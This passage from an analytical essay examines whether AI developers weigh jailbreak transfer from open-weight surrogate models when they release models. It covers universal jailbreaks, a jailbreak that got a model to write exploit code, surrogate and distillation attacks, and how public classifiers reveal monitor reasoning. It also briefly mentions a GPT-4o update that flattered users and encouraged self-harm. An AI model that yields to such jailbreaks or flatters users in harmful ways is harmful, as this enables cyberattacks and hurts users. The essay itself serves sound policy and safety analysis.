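OpenAI's more recent launches have followed a similar pattern. In 2026 the British institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. Penligent, a security company, reports that the institute then found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6. OpenAI fixed the reported attacks, and the institute expected further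 testing to find similar ones.

OpenAI also searches for jailbreaks itself. It used more than 700,000 hours of AI chip time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, and kept testing during the model's preview. These cases suggest that OpenAI tries to fix jailbreaks found before launch, but does not wait until testers can find no more before releasing a model.

### Why Anthropic split Fable from Mythos

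Anthropic went further in 2026, when it made wider access to a model depend on how well its safeguards resisted jailbreaks. In April, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Anthropic said at the time that it hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse.

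On 9 June 2026, Anthropic decided it had reached that point and released one underlying model in two forms. It released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that the safeguards had to withstand sustained and sophisticated attempts to bypass them, because criminals could make money from the model's hacking skills.

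When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to be cautious and accepted that they would catch some harmless requests. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate new jailbreaks.

Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours trying to jailbreak Fable for rewards, without finding a universal jailbreak. Another tester tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques on single harmful requests about cyberattacks, and Fable complied with none of the requests. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test, but Anthropic released Fable anyway. It thought preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible, and aimed to make them so slow and costly that it could detect them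 before anyone used them on a large scale.

This is the strongest example of jailbreaks shaping a hosted release. Anthropic stated the condition in advance, and it affected both when the public got access and what they got access to. But the launch post describes tests of Fable's own safeguards. Some of the 30 known techniques may have originated on open-weight models, but testing old techniques does not measure what an attacker could do by searching for new ones on a surrogate model.

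Anthropic came closest to the subject of surrogates when it discussed distillation. Fable's classifiers also screen for attempts to collect its answers in bulk to train a competing model, and Opus 4.8 answers those requests too. Anthropic said it was concerned about misuse of the copy itself, because distillation could spread abilities close to Fable's and someone might release the resulting model without suitable safeguards.

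A copy could also be a good surrogate for developing attacks. Zou and colleagues developed attacks on several open-weight models and found that those developed on a version of Meta's LLaMA trained on Claude's output transferred best, on average, to a group of hosted models. Blocking distillation may therefore make jailbreaks harder to prepare, though Anthropic did not give that as a reason.

The split remains in place. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, says that the company can offer Fable to all users because of the safeguards. Organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

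### The jailbreak that took Fable offline

A jailbreak led to the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their June launch. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using the two models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it cut off everyone.

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. They found the weakness on Fable itself. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company worked with the government on an improved classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned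 the next day.

Anthropic had opposed the order. On the day it cut off access, it argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow jailbreak, which unlocks only a little information in specific circumstances, was not a good enough reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It said that applying that standard to the whole industry would essentially stop all new launches of the most advanced models. Anthropic was not discussing transfer, so its argument does not count as dismissing transfer as a reason to withdraw a hosted model.

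Anthropic did cite an open-weight model in its defence. The company repeated the Amazon researchers' tasks on other models and found that several weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot's open-weight series, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could also write the same demonstration code. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had not given anyone access to Fable's special abilities. This was an argument about marginal risk, with Kimi as evidence of what people could already do without Fable. Anthropic did not raise the separate question of whether people could use Kimi to prepare an attack on Fable.

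In 2023, jailbreaks that worked on several companies' chatbots led only to a few blocked strings. In 2026, a narrow jailbreak of one product, Fable, led to its being off the market for nearly three weeks. The main differences were that Fable's underlying model was far better at hacking and that the government was willing to intervene. Somesh Jha, a Google researcher, had predicted part of this in 2023, when he told Metz that repeated discoveries of such jailbreaks could lead to laws controlling AI systems.

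### Sharing jailbreaks and keeping safeguards secret

After the suspension, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners on a common way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. It wanted developers to know which discoveries to deal with first, and governments to know when to act. The draft in *Redeploying Fable 5* scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes the user beyond what existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do.
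- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a real attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone else could obtain the technique.

None of these scores measures how many companies' models a jailbreak works on. A jailbreak developed on an open-weight model that also works on three hosted models would get the same breadth score as a jailbreak that gives the same help on only one of them. Its discoverability score might be higher if the open-weight model made the technique easier to find, but the draft mentions only specialist knowledge and whether the technique is already available online.

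The first criterion also changes over time. IT Brief New Zealand describes Anthropic's example of Log4Shell, a software flaw. A jailbreak that helped an attacker find the flaw before it was public would have given them a major advantage, but the same jailbreak would add nothing today because ordinary scanners can find the flaw. Better open-weight models would likewise make many jailbreaks of hosted models look less serious.

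Anthropic lets researchers who report a cybersecurity jailbreak of Fable 5 also report it to other affected developers, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. This could help contain a transferred jailbreak, but it does not affect whether or when a model is released. AI Frontiers adds that most developers exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Anthropic has also promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks and to let it test the new safeguards built in response.

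Developers also keep some details of their safeguards private to avoid helping attackers. OpenAI wrote a longer internal report on ChatGPT agent's safeguards but published only a summary, because the full version included "information potentially useful to attackers". Its work with the British institute supports that caution. The institute could read the reasoning of the model that monitored ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI said this made weaknesses easier to find than they would be for a malicious user. But three months after ChatGPT agent's launch, OpenAI published the gpt-oss-safeguard classifiers, whose reasoning anyone can read. If its hosted monitors closely resemble these classifiers, attackers now have some of the insight that OpenAI had previously given only to trusted testers.

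## Why is transfer missing from the stated reasons?

No developer has explained why its release documents leave out jailbreak transfer, so outsiders can only guess. Most plausibly, developers considered misuse of the open-weight model itself a larger and more lasting danger, and attackers already had other surrogate models. This explanation is weakest when a company releases an open-weight model closely related to its own much stronger hosted model, as Google and Meta have done.

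### Direct misuse as the larger danger

A developer that had thought about both jailbreak transfer and direct misuse of its open model might reasonably write only about direct misuse, because it is an easier way to get a harmful answer than finding a jailbreak on one model and hoping that it works on another. Someone who has a model's weights doesn't need a jailbreak, since they can remove the safety training. NTIA cited research in which doing this to a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 cost less than $200. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

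Anthropic's public arguments fit this explanation. The company stands to lose from jailbreaks that people develop on other companies' open-weight models. Yet according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an account in MIT Technology Review, it argued in September 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, poses a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it. Developers that publish weights may therefore have left out transfer for the same reason, rather than to hide an inconvenient risk.

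A jailbreak of a much stronger hosted model could give an attacker far more help than a weak open model with its safeguards removed. According to *Media Monitor*, the top eight models on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard were all closed in October 2026, with open models a few months behind. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

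On that estimate, a hacker who jailbreaks the best hosted model gets about half a year's head start over one who waits for an equally capable open model. That could matter a great deal in cybersecurity. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that security researchers think companies using closed models to find and patch flaws may have an advantage over attackers using open ones. A transferred jailbreak could remove that advantage before the companies have finished patching.

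The capability gap between closed and open models was wider in 2023, when GPT-4 was far ahead of Llama 2, so direct misuse is a less convincing explanation for why the reasons stated then don't mention transfer. It was also hard to say which danger was larger. NTIA wrote in 2024 that it was still unclear how the risk of jailbreaking future closed models for weapons information differed from the risk of modifying open ones.

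### How much one more surrogate adds

Developers may also have thought that attackers already had enough surrogates. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, the 2023 policy paper by Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, uses the term "counterfactual possession" for the general question of how likely an attacker would be to get the same knowledge without the publication.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how the argument works. Suppose each public model gives an attacker a chance *q* of finding a jailbreak that works on a particular hosted model, and that these chances are independent. If *N* models are already public, the chance that none of them works is (1 − *q*)^*N*. Publishing another model helps the attacker only if it works and all the others fail, so it adds

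*q*(1 − *q*)^*N*

to the attacker's chance of success. The table uses a *q* of 20% for an ordinary open-weight model and a chance of 60% for a close relative of the hosted model.

| Model released | Models already public | Attacker's chance before | Attacker's chance after | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0 | 0% | 20% | 20 points |
| Ordinary model | 10 | 89.3% | 91.4% | 2.1 points |
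| Close relative of the hosted model | 10 | 89.3% | 95.7% | 6.4 points |

With ten models already public, releasing even the close relative raises the attacker's chance of success by only about six percentage points. The tenth developer to publish could truthfully say that its own model added less than three points, even though the ten releases together raised that chance from zero to 89%.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because open-weight models often share training data and methods, and some are trained on the output of the same hosted models. Kapoor and colleagues discuss the related worry that widespread reliance on the same models leads to simultaneous failures. They think open models may reduce this problem, because people can customise them in different ways.

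Suppose instead that the ten existing models are so alike that they either all work as surrogates or all fail. The attacker's chance is then 20%, the same as with one model, and an eleventh model of the same kind adds nothing. But if the close relative's 60% chance is independent of the others, it adds 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 percentage points. The argument that surrogates already exist is therefore strong when a company publishes one more model of a familiar kind, but may fail badly when it publishes a relative of its own hosted model.

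The calculation also leaves out direct attacks on the hosted model. If these would succeed half the time, independently of whether a surrogate works, every added figure halves. But old surrogates may become less useful as the hosted model changes, so *N* should include only those that still resemble it.

OpenAI used similar reasoning about biology when it compared gpt-oss with existing open models, but no developer has applied it publicly to jailbreak transfer.

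### Who suffers the harm, and who can repair it

A developer might ignore transfer because the damage falls on other companies. This could explain why a company such as Moonshot says nothing about attacks on Claude or GPT. The explanation is less convincing for Google and OpenAI, which also have hosted models to protect.

Google's and OpenAI's release documents don't mention transfer, and neither do Moonshot's. If self-interest were the main explanation, Google and OpenAI should have written more about it than Moonshot did. They may have had a different selfish motive for silence, since discussing transfer would have advertised a weakness in their main products. But if self-interest can explain silence from every kind of company, we can't tell from the documents whether it is the right explanation.

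Companies that host models can also strengthen the hosted model instead of withholding the open one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* gives an example of how hosted and open models differ. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to its hosted GPT-4o after outside testing found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have recalled gpt-oss-120b in the same way, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

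Companies have a commercial incentive to make such repairs. In *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter* (2025), Kolter, who co-wrote the 2023 transfer paper, said companies have a clear business reason to fix prompt injection, because nobody will use an AI agent that sometimes leaks their data. A team deciding whether to publish weights could therefore leave transfer to the colleagues who defend the hosted product.

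However, fixing one jailbreak doesn't stop an attacker from going back to the surrogate to find another. Seger and colleagues pointed out that the 2023 method could produce new attack strings automatically and without limit. Monitoring helps most when an attacker needs many answers over a long period, which experts told Anthropic was true of biological weapons. An attacker looking for a single critical flaw in infrastructure may need only a few answers, and could get them before anyone notices.

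### Whether developers could have measured it

Angell and colleagues describe transfer as inconsistent and unpredictable, so a developer might have left transfer out of its stated reasons because it couldn't reliably estimate it before a release. But their experiments suggest a partial test. They gave pairs of models the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded how each model represented every prompt internally. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others that each model represented most similarly, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. Pairs with a large overlap also tended to share jailbreaks.

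A developer could run this comparison without first finding a jailbreak, but would need access to the internals of both models. Google could compare Gemma with Gemini, and OpenAI could compare gpt-oss with o3, but Moonshot could not compare Kimi with Claude.

The test would be better at flagging a risky release than at showing that a release was safe, because jailbreaks also transferred well between some pairs of models with little overlap. Angell and colleagues ran it only on open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for today's hosted models. The test also leaves out filters and account monitoring.

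Attackers can also train a released surrogate to be more similar to its target. Angell and colleagues trained student models on other models' answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, adding some refusals so that the students would keep their safety training. Jailbreaks found on the students then worked better on the models that had supplied the answers. A test before release could therefore underestimate the eventual risk. The same result weakens the case for withholding any one model, because an attacker who could collect enough answers from the hosted model could train a different open model instead.

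If transfer had been too hard to measure, a careful developer could have said so. Wallace and colleagues explained why they left AI self-improvement out of their tests of gpt-oss, but not why they left out transfer.

### The case for counting transfer

Seger and colleagues listed jailbreaks that transfer to closed models among the dangers of publishing weights, along with deleted filters and harmful fine-tuning. A developer has reason to consider transfer even when its own model is harmless, because the damage depends on what the closed model can do.

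Attackers can train a better surrogate, which strengthens the case for counting transfer as a risk. Researchers still often leave it off their lists. In their executive summary, Seger and colleagues recommend that developers test for dangerous capabilities and consider how people might modify the model, but their recommendations don't mention attacks on other models. Kapoor and colleagues left transfer out of the seven kinds of misuse they surveyed, and listed the 2023 transfer paper in a table of research that open models had made possible. One of their co-authors worked at Hugging Face, which cited the transfer paper in a similar way in its comment to NTIA a month later.

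In March 2026, Seger, Kolter and others published *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Its section on why the risks of open-weight models are hard to manage covers six difficulties, including removable filters and complicated supply chains, but not transfer.

These omissions suggest a more ordinary explanation for the companies' silence: they may have overlooked transfer because the lists of risks they work from leave it out. Such lists usually sort risks by the kind of harm, such as biological weapons, or by what people do to the open-weight model. Transfer doesn't fit well under either, because it can lead to many kinds of harm and does so through a different model.

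The main counterargument, which Hugging Face made to NTIA, is that open models help defenders find the same flaws. The companies' quick fixes in 2023 support this. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues that open models also speed up AI safety research, which benefits from open weights somewhat more than other work does.

To weigh the two sides, Seger and colleagues used five questions from earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe:

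- Would attackers or defenders have obtained the knowledge anyway?
- Are they able to use it?
- How many more people will help look for solutions?
- Do effective solutions exist?
- How easily can those solutions spread?

For ordinary software, publication often favours defenders because patches are fairly easy to write, usually fix the flaw completely and reach users through automatic updates. Seger and colleagues tentatively concluded that publishing highly capable AI models favours attackers, partly because fixes are imperfect and people with downloaded copies may never install them.

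A fix for a transferred jailbreak may be imperfect, but the hosted model's developer can deploy it to every user at once by updating its own servers. The defenders' argument is therefore stronger for transfer than for direct misuse of an open-weight model.

But defenders don't always need public weights. A company that owns both models can look for shared flaws privately before release. Seger and colleagues suggested giving selected auditors restricted downloads and paying the public to report safety problems. Full publication helps most with finding flaws that the company and its chosen testers would have missed.

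### What silence can prove

A document's failure to mention transfer is evidence that transfer didn't matter only if the document would probably have mentioned it otherwise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that transfer influenced a release. If it did, a detailed safety report would mention it 80% of the time, and a short launch post 10% of the time. Neither would mention transfer if it had played no part. Its absence from the detailed report then lowers the chance from 20% to about 5%, but its absence from the launch post lowers it only to about 18%.

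OpenAI's paper and model card for gpt-oss come closest to a detailed report. Google's comment to NTIA, which lists six risks, is also fairly strong evidence. Meta's launch post for Muse Spark Open gave only brief safety reasons, so the absence of transfer from it is weaker evidence. The same is true of news accounts of DeepSeek's policy.

Some releases offer almost nothing to examine. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without publicly assessing them against its own safety framework. The framework didn't commit Meta to publishing such an assessment. Mistral had published only a framework for moderating inputs. The paper also found no common industry standard for deciding when to publish weights, so companies broke no agreed reporting rule by leaving transfer out.

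Several documents from one company that don't mention transfer are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the same staff may have written them from the same list of risks. The public record also contains more about released models than withheld ones, because a developer usually writes a model card for a model it releases but may publish nothing about one it abandons. If a company ever withheld a model because of transfer, outsiders might not know that the model existed.

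### Zico Kolter and private deliberation

Companies may also have discussed transfer in private. OpenAI is the best place to look for signs of this, because Kolter chairs its Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* says that company leaders will brief the committee on safety tests for major releases, and that the committee can delay a release until safety concerns are addressed.

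Kolter already held the post when OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025. If OpenAI overlooked transfer, it was not because nobody in a senior safety role knew about it. But his position does not show that the committee discussed transfer, or how closely it examined the release. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* credits a different body, the Safety Advisory Group, with reviewing the malicious fine-tuning tests.

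Three months after the release, Kolter told the Associated Press that his committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He would not say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential (O'Brien 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). His refusal does not indicate whether the committee has ever intervened, or how often.

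Kolter's concerns in that interview included agents that leak data after reading malicious text, the security of model weights, models that help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and harm to users' mental health. He did not mention attacks that transfer from open models to hosted ones, but a short newspaper interview might not cover them.

He had spoken more directly about open weights in the February 2025 conversation, giving his personal views. He worried that competitors could distil a hosted model and publish the copy, even if its developer guarded the weights well. He hoped developers would not release a model that could take over the world simply because they considered themselves open-source companies.

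Kolter was willing to see some models withheld because of what they could do. He did not raise the possibility that open models would help people jailbreak hosted ones. But he said a full account of security had to include open releases, even of less capable models, because people might be able to improve them with a hosted model's help.

Better evidence may still emerge. O'Brien reports that OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general lets Kolter attend all meetings of the for-profit company's board and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions. Records of those discussions could show whether anyone raised transfer before a release, and such records sometimes become public, as Altman's 2022 email to the board did.
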